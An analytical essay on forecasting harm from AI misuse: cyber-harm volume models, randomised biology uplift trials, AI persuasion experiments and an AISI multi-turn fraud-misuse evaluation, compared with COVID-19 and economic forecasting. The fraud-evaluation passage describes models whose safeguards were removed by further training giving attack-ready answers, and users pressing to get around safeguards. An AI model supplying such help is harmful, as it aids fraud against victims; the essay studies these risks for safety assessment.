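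A better test would compare each factor in the model with its own data for one kind of crime. For ransomware, that means counting active groups, attempts and successful attacks in the same population before and after a jump in AI capability. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so the success rate would be the hardest to check. Murray and colleagues argue in the method paper that numbers at least make such a review possible. A forecast of a tenfold rise in yearly harm is easier to refute than a forecast of "significant" harm.

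### Using the product to set limits

AI companies' own cyber limits are hard to compare. OpenAI bases its limits on what a model can do, Google DeepMind bases its limit on expected harm, and Anthropic has none. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" risk and introduced safeguards under its own rules. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated attack. It triggered no formal cyber rule, but Anthropic still restricted access to it.

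Anterola and colleagues try to put all such limits on one scale by calculating expected harm with a product much like SaferAI's. They start from an estimate by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, choosing the number of attempts, success rates and damage so that the total comes out at $500 billion. For each type, the harm from AI is

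extra share of attempts × baseline attempts × success rate with AI × damage per success

For phishing, they assume that a publicly available model as strong as Mythos Preview adds 20% to a baseline of 80 million attempts, that 12% of the extra attempts succeed, and that each success costs $10,000. This gives an added cost of $19.2 billion. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year.

The researchers compare this yearly total with $1 billion, the damage threshold at which California's AI law SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic. They use the threshold only as a reference point, because it applies to a single incident and their total comes from mostly small crimes. Safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service allows to bring the total below $1 billion.

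The extra attempts are the weak point. Nobody has measured them, and the answer scales directly with them:

| Complete simulated attacks in AISI's test | Harm with the assumed extra attempts | Harm with half as many |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49.9 billion | $25.0 billion |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion | $28.0 billion |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion | $34.0 billion |

The estimated harm from an AI model that never completes the simulated attack would still be about fifty times the $1 billion reference. Most of the estimate comes from assuming that AI leads to many more phishing emails, invoice frauds and other simple attacks, and this assumption doesn't depend on the test result. At the same success rates, the Mythos Preview total would drop below $1 billion only if there were about 68 times fewer extra attempts. For phishing, that means an increase of 0.3% instead of 20%.

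The formula also applies AI's higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If AI raised the success rate of the 80 million existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, harm would rise by another $16 billion, which the formula omits. With no extra attempts, the formula would give zero harm even if AI made every existing attacker more successful.

The evidence only loosely constrains the number of attempts. For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues assume 2,000 attempts a year in SaferAI's baseline, while Anterola and colleagues assume 500,000. The two figures don't contradict each other, because SaferAI's scenario covers only ten groups and one way of getting in. But Anterola and colleagues chose theirs to fit the $500 billion total, and they accept that their figure is not independent evidence.

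They think the volume may even be too low, because AI agents working on their own could launch far more attacks than people can. But they also assume that defence doesn't improve. If defenders' use of AI prevented half of the additional harm from simple attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Preventing all of that additional harm would leave about $18 billion.

For more advanced attacks, they use the test result directly as the success rate, so six completions in ten attempts become a 60% chance of success against a real company. This estimate is probably much too high, because AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and the model starts inside it.

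The estimated effect of restricting access is also a guess. Anterola and colleagues assume that releasing the weights doubles the harm relative to a public service, while checking users' identities cuts it to between 0.1% and 9%, depending on the attacker. On those assumptions, a model available only to checked users would cause $0.32 billion of harm a year, below the reference. They present this as a target that auditors should test.

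Their proposed limit doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It applies once a model's rate of completing AISI's simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run can't trigger the limit. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to put the lower end above zero. For one success in ten attempts, the 95% interval starts at 0.25%. To keep a single lucky run from triggering the limit, they would have to require the lower end to exceed a higher figure, such as 5%.

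### Biological weapons and the limits of scoring

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't yet set a limit. In their cyber model, researchers can use breach reports and similar records to correct bad estimates of attempts, success or damage. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no usable records exist for any of the three. Experts can still estimate them, but nobody can check those estimates against past outcomes.

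The structure of the product also matters more here. Some steps depend on information, where AI can help a lot, and others on materials and laboratory skill. If an information step succeeds half the time and two physical steps succeed 5% of the time each, the chance of completing all three is 0.125%, and perfect information raises it only to 0.25%. This is reassuring while the physical steps remain hard, but automated laboratories may make them easier. Attackers may also have several ways to complete a step. Two independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 9.75% chance that at least one works, so a model with a single route would understate the risk by almost half.

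Test scores allow forecasters to check part of a linked risk model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, Anterola and colleagues give scores of about 52% for leading models, about 30% for GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and about 22% for human experts. Forecasters who predicted when AI would outscore experts on this test can therefore check their dates. The test results don't show whether the higher scores made an attack more likely.

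The method paper describes work by Halstead and Righetti that uses a more concrete condition for this link. They ask how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science students able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. A test score can't show that this condition has been met, because it doesn't measure what students can do in a laboratory.

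Even if it had been met, the link would be very hard to score. Suppose one expert now puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 0.1% and another puts it at 0.5%. The probability of ten years without an attack is 99% on the first estimate and 95% on the second, so seeing no attack in that time would barely favour the first expert.

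## Controlled trials that measure one link

Researchers can test directly whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. In a randomised uplift trial, they recruit people to attempt a task, assign them by lot to work with or without AI, and compare how many in each group succeed. The usual summary is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

A ratio of 2 means AI doubled the success rate, and a ratio below 1 means people succeeded less often with AI than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

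Everyone in such a trial has agreed to attempt the task, so the ratio doesn't measure how many more people would try if AI made the task look easier. It also doesn't measure how much damage a success would do. In the volume model, it gives only the change in the probability of success.

### A laboratory trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked on five tasks related to producing a virus. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three of those tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had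 used AI.

Four people completed the sequence with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 350 people in each group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot, argues that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power and instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, but a linked model needs a numerical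 estimate of uplift.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis that they had not planned in advance, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated ratio was 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 (the same upper limit as before, by coincidence), and the estimated chance that AI helps at all was about 86%. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, the share of participants who got that far was larger in the AI group. On the one core task that most participants completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

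The result is more informative as a difference in percentage points than as a ratio. Halstead and Righetti's condition for a higher epidemic risk was a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science students able to make a pathogen. For the core sequence, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not raise novices' success on these tasks by 10 points, and making a pathogen requires more than these tasks. The ratio of success rates could still be large because the rate without AI is so small.

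AI seems to help novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This ratio isn't strictly comparable with the laboratory one, because it measures accuracy on questions and the other measures completion of a laboratory task.

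One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, also found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts because newer models could quickly improve the advice but may do much less for manual skill.

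### Persuasion by AI and by people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. In the fourth, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

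| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them | AI's effect divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points | 1.4 |
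| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 |
| Professional canvassers, donations | 6.6 pence | 14.7 pence | 3.2 |

These ratios measure what someone would gain by replacing a human persuader with AI. Measuring how much AI helps a human persuader would require a different trial, one that gives AI to a random half of the persuaders. The gain from replacement also depends on who is replaced, so a fraud ring that pays unskilled people to chat with victims would gain more than one that pays skilled persuaders.

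The donation experiment comes closest to testing fraud because people gave up real money. But the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio of 3.2 is very uncertain. Giving part of a small bonus to a well-known charity is also very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

AI's lead seems to come from the amount it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. A scammer using AI to pose as a human on a dating site would have to accept similar limits. The AI would still persuade about as well as a coached debater, whose effect was twice that of a random online worker.

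AI's effect on attitudes also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. This decline matters for political campaigns, but much less for fraud, where the victim may have sent the money by the end of the conversation.

### Scoring advice on fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested 14 models without human participants. The researchers sent the models a series of requests about romance scams, impersonation of company heads and identity theft. Another model graded the 20,088 answers on a six-point scale for how ready they were to use. Of these answers, 88.5% scored two or less (a refusal or generic information) and 5.6% scored four or more (material ready for immediate use).

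Mai and colleagues conclude that the models give relatively little uplift unless the user tries hard to get around safeguards. But nobody attempted a fraud with or without the models' answers, so the study can't provide a risk ratio. The researchers also didn't measure how the models compare with web search, and relied on experts' judgment of what a search would find.

The overall average probably understates what a determined offender could get. Half of the prompts openly stated a criminal purpose, whereas an offender can disguise requests and choose the most helpful model. Two of the models had further training to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers scored four or more. One of these models was a small version of Llama 3.1, so the scores measure willingness to help as well as ability. They are better for estimating how often attackers get past safeguards than how often fraud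 succeeds. Murray and colleagues left that first factor out of their cyber model.

### From a risk ratio to a range of harm

If AI changes only the probability of success in the volume model, the other factors cancel out:

harm with AI / harm without AI = risk ratio

Suppose a type of attack would cause $100 million of harm a year without AI, and AI raises its success rate as much as in the pooled laboratory estimate. Expected harm with AI is then $142 million, with a range from $74 million to $262 million. This assumes that every attacker uses AI. If only a share a of otherwise similar attackers do, the multiplier is

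1 + a × (risk ratio − 1)

If half of attackers use AI, the range for the multiplier narrows from 0.74–2.62 to 0.87–1.81. The evidence is no stronger, and the narrower range leaves out any new attackers whom AI attracts.

### Does uplift on one task carry over to the whole chain?

The calculation also assumes that uplift on one task equals uplift on the whole attack. This holds if AI changes the chance of passing only one step. If AI multiplied the chance of passing each of three steps by 1.42, the uplift for the whole attack would be 1.42³, or about 2.9.

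Hong and colleagues used the same pooled model to estimate the uplift for all three core tasks and got 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. This is slightly lower than the figure for a single typical task, and the compounded figure of 2.9 is above the range. The core tasks may have benefited less than a typical task would, but differences between people can also prevent uplift from compounding.

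Suppose that 10% of novices are gifted and pass any step 80% of the time, with or without AI. AI raises everyone else's chance of passing a step from 10% to 20%. The average success rate per step rises from 17% to 26%, an increase of about 50%. But almost everyone who passes three steps in a row is gifted, so the success rate for the whole chain rises only from 5.2% to 5.8%, an increase of about 12%. A forecaster who applied the single-step increase to the whole chain would predict too much harm. The forecast could instead be too low if AI helps most with a step that stops nearly everyone.

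The three core tasks left out parts of the chain. The researchers supplied the materials and a working laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. If the missing steps are equally hard for everyone, they lower the success rates with and without AI by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. But the ratio for the full chain is lower than the measured one if people who got through the early steps only with AI's help are more likely to fail at the later ones.

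In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed experts and experienced forecasters, who also expected only part of the uplift to carry over to outbreak risk. When they assumed a fivefold uplift in a future trial, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Some of that risk comes from laboratory accidents, which better-equipped novices would hardly affect.

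Real offenders differ from the participants too. Most participants were undergraduates who worked four hours a day and could not ask anyone for help. An offender can work longer and find a collaborator, but may have to use a model whose safety classifiers are on. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes in a post for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. He adds that this trial tested only novices, and that testing whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder.

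### Predicting uplift for newer models

The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out 180 days later. The best models' time horizon would have doubled once or twice in those 180 days, based on METR's range of doubling times. Righetti says four leading models appeared while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

He suggests running a trial about every six months and using cheaper tests to assess the models released in between. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap because most of the costs are fixed. The plan depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, so it doesn't work for models with downloadable weights.

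Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting uplift from test scores with a regression:

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + …

U is performance with AI divided by performance without it, each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores alone and run a human trial if the prediction crossed a set limit. A forecaster could use the same formula to turn a capability curve into an uplift curve. The formula also needs a constant, because without one it gives an uplift of 0 for a model that scores zero on every benchmark, when the uplift should be 1.

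Estimating the weights requires results for many models on the same task, with similar participants and the same measure of success. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations of harmful tasks, most of them by AI companies, and only one has public data. The tasks range from answering questions to planning attacks, and several reports omit the sample size. None of the evaluations covers more than three models. In one, uplift rose from 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Three results are too few to estimate the weights, because a regression with a constant and two benchmarks will almost always fit three points perfectly, even if the benchmarks have nothing to do with uplift.

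Better-designed trials would still produce noisy estimates. If researchers repeated the laboratory trial with a newer model and got an equally wide range, the uplift per task would have to rise from 1.4 to about 3.5 before the difference between the two trials was statistically clear. Smaller increases could matter for risk, but two trials of this size probably wouldn't detect them.

The weights may also change as people get better at using AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. The novices had older models, which may explain some of this gap, but Zhang also found that models alone often beat the novices they were assisting. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. If users learn to use the same models better, uplift will rise without any change in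 benchmark scores.

Trials with newer models have begun. The persuasion experiments included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026. MATS's *Active Site* describes a 2026 study of novices by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the 2025 laboratory trial. One proposed project would combine the data from both studies to estimate how participants would have done with a different model. It would then backtest the estimates against real results left out of the fit.

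Before the 2025 results came out, Parry and colleagues' median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, about five times the actual share of 5.2%. After seeing the results, respondents predicted 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. In an AI group of 77, the difference between 5.2% and 7% is one or two people.

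## How both approaches performed in epidemics and economics

Nobody seems to have scored a linked model and a separate curve on the same AI misuse data. The backtest on AI incident counts compared a curve with a flat average, and Cebrian and colleagues had no linked model to compare with their projections. The closest work, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), examined whether a model that withholds dangerous information in a small test will reveal it after release, when it receives far more requests. The researchers had another model write many requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, then compared a forecast based on the most extreme responses with one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all responses. Both forecasts start from the same test responses, so the comparison can't show whether a linked model does better than a separate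 curve.

Epidemiologists and economists have faced similar choices, and they know how their forecasts turned out. COVID-19 is an especially useful example because one prominent institute switched from a curve to a linked model within six weeks.

### A curve fitted to deaths

In late March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published a forecast of COVID-19 deaths for every US state. It did not model infections. It assumed that cumulative deaths in each place, relative to population, would follow an S-curve:

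D(t) = (P/2) × (1 + erf(a × (t − b)))

P is the final death total, b is the day on which daily deaths peak, and a sets how fast the total rises. Erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape. Daily deaths therefore follow a bell curve, so they fall exactly as fast as they rose and never rise again.

IHME made this choice because tests were scarce, which made death counts more reliable than case counts, and because early transmission models assumed that people would go on mixing as before. Under that assumption, the models implied that 25% to 70% of people would catch the virus and that millions of Americans would die. In Wuhan, however, strict distancing had nearly stopped new infections by the time 0.5% of the population had tested positive.

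But most US states had seen only the start of their curves, which contains little information about the final total. IHME therefore relied largely on Wuhan, where the wave was almost over. It estimated how the timing of distancing measures had affected the total and the peak there, and assumed that every US state would have all the measures in place within a week and keep them. IHME thus built one link into the curve, from distancing to deaths, and estimated its strength largely from a single city.

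IHME's first forecast was 81,114 US deaths over four months, with a 95% range from 38,242 to 162,106. In April it lowered the forecast to about 60,000. According to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, the US passed that figure before the end of the month and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July. The original range included that total, but deaths fell much more slowly than IHME had forecast. It had expected fewer than 10 deaths a day by early June, and the average over May and June was roughly 1,000.

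Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) had criticized the curve in *Caution Warranted* in mid-April, while IHME was still using it. They compared it to Farr's law, an old method that treats epidemics as bell curves, and objected that many bell curves fit the early data equally well. They also doubted that other regions would repeat the pattern of places that had controlled the virus quickly. China had imposed severe restrictions after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely. The curve also could not produce a second wave, which was possible wherever restrictions ended.

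Their evidence of instability is less conclusive. IHME's forecast for New York rose 52%, from 10,243 deaths on 27 March to 15,546 on 30 March. The jump shows that a hospital could not rely much on the central number, but it doesn't prove that the earlier range of 5,167 to 26,444 was too narrow, because the new figure was still well inside it.

IHME also miscalculated its uncertainty ranges by fitting cumulative deaths as if each day's error were independent of the last. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) explain in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* that each day's cumulative total includes the previous day's, so the errors are correlated and the calculated uncertainty is too small. Anyone who fits a curve to the running total of AI incidents can make the same mistake, but using yearly or monthly counts avoids most of it.

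### Following infections instead

A transmission model moves people between groups. In its simplest form, with deaths added, it is

dS/dt = −βIS

dI/dt = βIS − γI

dD/dt = f × γI

S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, I is the share who are infectious, and D is the share who have died. β is the rate of transmission, γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious, and f is the share of those people who die rather than recover. Many models also include people who have caught the virus but cannot pass it on yet. These are called SEIR models (susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered).

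Suppose the transmission rate β is 0.3 a day and the recovery rate γ is 0.1. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day and double every 3.5 days. If distancing cuts β to 0.05, infections shrink by about 5% a day. If people then return to normal while 95% of them are still susceptible, infections grow at 0.3 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.185 a day, almost as fast as at the start. The model produces a second wave because it includes the number of people who can still catch the virus.

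The model can fail as badly as the curve if β stays fixed. With these numbers, infections keep growing until only a third of the population is susceptible, which is how the early models projected millions of deaths. People and governments reacted long before then, so the links from infection to death could be roughly right while the forecast was far too high.

IHME used its curve for public forecasts until 29 April. On 4 May it added an SEIR model as a second stage but kept a fitted death curve as the first. On 29 May it replaced the first stage with a flexible fit to the relationship between cumulative deaths and cumulative cases. The new model could account for mobility, testing and changes in distancing rules, and *The Use of System Dynamics Methodology* notes that it could therefore predict a resurgence after governments relaxed the rules. By October, Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020)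 were using the transmission model for policy scenarios in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*.

### Scores for seven international models

In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) screened 386 models and found only seven that covered at least five countries and had dated, published forecasts that could be scored. The researchers were from IHME, whose model was one of the seven, but they published their data and code.

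The main measure was the median absolute percentage error in cumulative deaths. For forecasts released in October 2020, this error rose from 1.0% one week ahead to 26.9% twelve weeks ahead. At twelve weeks, the University of Southern California's SIKJalpha model had the lowest error (23.7%), followed by IHME (24.6%), and MIT's DELPHI model had the highest (36.4%). The timing of peaks was harder to predict, and forecasts made eight weeks before a peak in daily deaths missed its date by a median of 29 days.

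Friedman and colleagues call the performance surprisingly good, but cumulative deaths are easy to predict. If a country has had 100,000 deaths and another 10,000 people die over the next six weeks, a forecaster who predicted no further deaths would be off by only 9%. The study doesn't compare the models with a simple baseline like this. It also provides little evidence about how well curves perform, because nearly all the models included transmission in some form.

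In a preprint with the same title, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020) scored IHME's original curve separately. Its forecasts made eight weeks ahead missed the date of the peak by a median of 27 days, tying with SIKJalpha for the best result. The average model missed by 30 days and the worst by 54. So the curve did no worse than transmission models at timing peaks, at least in the first wave. IHME used it for only five weeks, and it was never used to forecast a second wave, where its shape would have been a much bigger handicap.

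The same preprint shows that linked models can differ widely in accuracy. Among July forecasts, IHME's transmission model had a median error of 23.7% after twelve weeks, compared with 98.8% for Imperial College London's model. Imperial's model tended to overestimate deaths. Its standard forecast assumed that mobility and restrictions would stay at current levels, which leaves out people's response to a worsening outbreak.

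### Scores against a simple baseline

The strongest evidence comes from Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. Over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021, they collected 28 models' forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 deaths, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. One model was a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week, with a range based on past weekly changes. Another was an *ensemble*, which for most of the period took the median of all the submitted forecasts.

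They scored whole ranges, because a forecaster should lose points both for missing the outcome and for giving a uselessly wide range. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

If a 50% range runs from 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the score is the width of the range (20) plus 4 times the distance by which it missed (10), which equals 60. Lower scores are better. Cramer and colleagues combined such scores for many ranges with the error of the median forecast. They then adjusted for how difficult each model's forecasts were and divided by the baseline's score, so a result below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

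The ensemble scored 0.61, the best result of all. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline and 9 did not. Five of the groups in Friedman and colleagues' study also appear here:

| Model | Method | Error relative to the baseline | 95% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Combines all submitted forecasts | 0.61 | 90% |
| SIKJalpha | Transmission, with infection rates that change over time | 0.75 | 52% |
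| IHME | Transmission, starting from fitted deaths | 0.79 | 59% |
| Los Alamos | Growth rate of cases, then a constant death rate | 0.85 | 83% |
| DELPHI | Transmission, with adjustments for government response | 0.99 | 82% |
| Baseline | Repeats the latest week | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA | Transmission, including unreported cases | 1.37 | 31% |

The Los Alamos model, the closest of these to an extrapolated curve, did better than two transmission models and worse than two others. Among all 28 models, some of the best performers modeled transmission and others mainly extrapolated patterns. Cramer and colleagues can't say which features made a model accurate, because the teams also differed in data, skill and the care they took with uncertainty. A fair test would have one team change a single feature and nothing else.

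The table also shows that a good central forecast can come with a poor range. SIKJalpha's 95% ranges contained the outcome only about half the time. The baseline was much less accurate on average, but its ranges reflected the uncertainty in its forecasts far better.

Every model was less accurate further ahead, but the advantage over the baseline grew. One week ahead, 11 models had a lower average error than the baseline, and the best model's error was 30% lower. Four weeks ahead, 19 models beat the baseline, and the best model's error was 43% lower. This is some support for modelling more than the latest value, but not for linked models specifically, because the baseline can't rise or fall, so beating it is only weak evidence that a model would beat a curve.

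When trends turned, most models predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Even the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time during some waves, including one in North Dakota. Sudhakar and colleagues found that a University of Texas transmission model for the Austin area predicted too many hospital patients up to 20 days ahead, most of all during surges. A forecaster can therefore underestimate a surge by expecting little change or overestimate it by expecting transmission to continue unchecked.

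The ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in every location. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. Taking a median limits the effect of one very bad forecast, and some of the remaining errors cancel out. More complex ways of combining forecasts were slightly more accurate on average but less consistent. Misuse forecasters could combine curves and linked models in the same way, although errors will cancel less if everyone relies on the same few company reports.

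### Direct and iterated forecasts in economics

Economists have a related choice when they forecast a monthly series a year ahead. They can estimate how one month depends on the last and apply that relation twelve times, which gives an *iterated* forecast:

y(t + 1) = a + b × y(t)

Or they can estimate the twelve-month relation in a single step, which gives a *direct* forecast:

y(t + 12) = c + d × y(t)

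Iterating looks risky because errors compound. If b is really 0.9 and a is zero, 28% of today's value remains after twelve months, but a forecaster who estimates b at 0.95 will predict 54%. A direct forecast avoids this compounding but relies on fewer independent observations. The years from 1959 to 2002 contain 528 months but only 44 non-overlapping twelve-month periods.

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly US economic series, fitting models to earlier data and scoring their forecasts on later data. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, particularly when the models could use many past months, and their advantage grew with the horizon. In theory, iterated forecasts make better use of the data if the one-month model is right, while direct forecasts lose less accuracy if it is wrong.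 For these series, making better use of the data usually mattered more.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann likewise found in later simulations (*Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*) that iterated forecasts do better with small samples and long horizons, and that direct forecasts may do better when the model misdescribes how the series develops. Samples of AI misuse are small, and models of it probably misdescribe how it develops, so these findings don't favour either approach.

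The comparison only partly resembles the choice between linked models and separate curves. An iterated forecast repeats one relation through time, while a linked model of misuse joins different relations that each need their own data. When economists use only a series' own past values, both of their methods count as separate curves. The result still refutes the general argument against linked models that adding steps always adds more error than it removes. But the economists could estimate their step from hundreds of months of data, whereas some links in a misuse model are based on a few experts' guesses.

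### How far the results carry over to AI misuse

Deaths follow infections by a few weeks, so many of the people who would die in the next fortnight had already caught the virus. This gave the transmission models an advantage that forecasters of AI misuse mostly lack. Of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues scored, 24 used case counts, including models that mainly extrapolated patterns. In a volume model with a known lag between exposure and harm, a forecaster can similarly use past exposure to predict harm up to one lag ahead. Forecasters rarely know the lag that well for AI misuse, even for a case as closely investigated as the 2025 espionage campaign.

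Biology also keeps some epidemic links fairly stable, although viruses can mutate, and the Alpha and Delta variants caused new waves. The Lucas critique is a bigger problem for the link between access and misuse because offenders, unlike viruses, can read a bank's security policy and choose another victim. The closest counterpart in an epidemic model is β, which depends partly on how people behave. It was also the parameter that early transmission models got most wrong. Borrowing methods from epidemiology is therefore risky, as Abraham and colleagues' poor results with phases for self-driving cars also suggest.

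Epidemic forecasters also had more chances to learn from their errors than misuse forecasters do. Cramer and colleagues could compare models on about 17,000 combinations of week, place and horizon, and teams could correct their models after every wave. IHME changed its model with nearly every release. The FBI has published only one yearly total for AI-related complaints, so a misuse forecaster who repeats IHME's mistake of relying on one nearly complete curve, perhaps from an older type of fraud, may not find out for years.

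Epidemics can grow much faster than AI capability, however. In the worked example above, infections double eight times in four weeks. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks, eight doublings take just over three years. The fact that epidemic forecasts are poor beyond a few weeks therefore doesn't mean that forecasts of AI misuse become useless that quickly, though offenders' activity may grow at a very different rate from capability.

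Accuracy on past waves also wouldn't show that a linked model can predict a safeguard's effect. Friedman and colleagues point out that for policy scenarios, the error in the predicted difference between two scenarios matters more than the error in the standard forecast. That error is extremely hard to measure because only one of the scenarios can happen. A transmission model could predict deaths well while overestimating the effect of closing schools, if some other error offset it. Similarly, a misuse model could predict total fraud correctly while overestimating the effect of identity checks.

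These studies mostly score forecasts of the volume of something that is already happening. The closest they come to testing forecasts of first occurrences is in sub-Saharan Africa in mid-2020, where forecasters had to predict whether and when large outbreaks would begin. Among July forecasts, that region had the largest median error at six weeks, 24.7%. Those forecasters had already seen the same virus spread through dozens of other countries, whereas a type of misuse that has never occurred has no earlier cases to observe.
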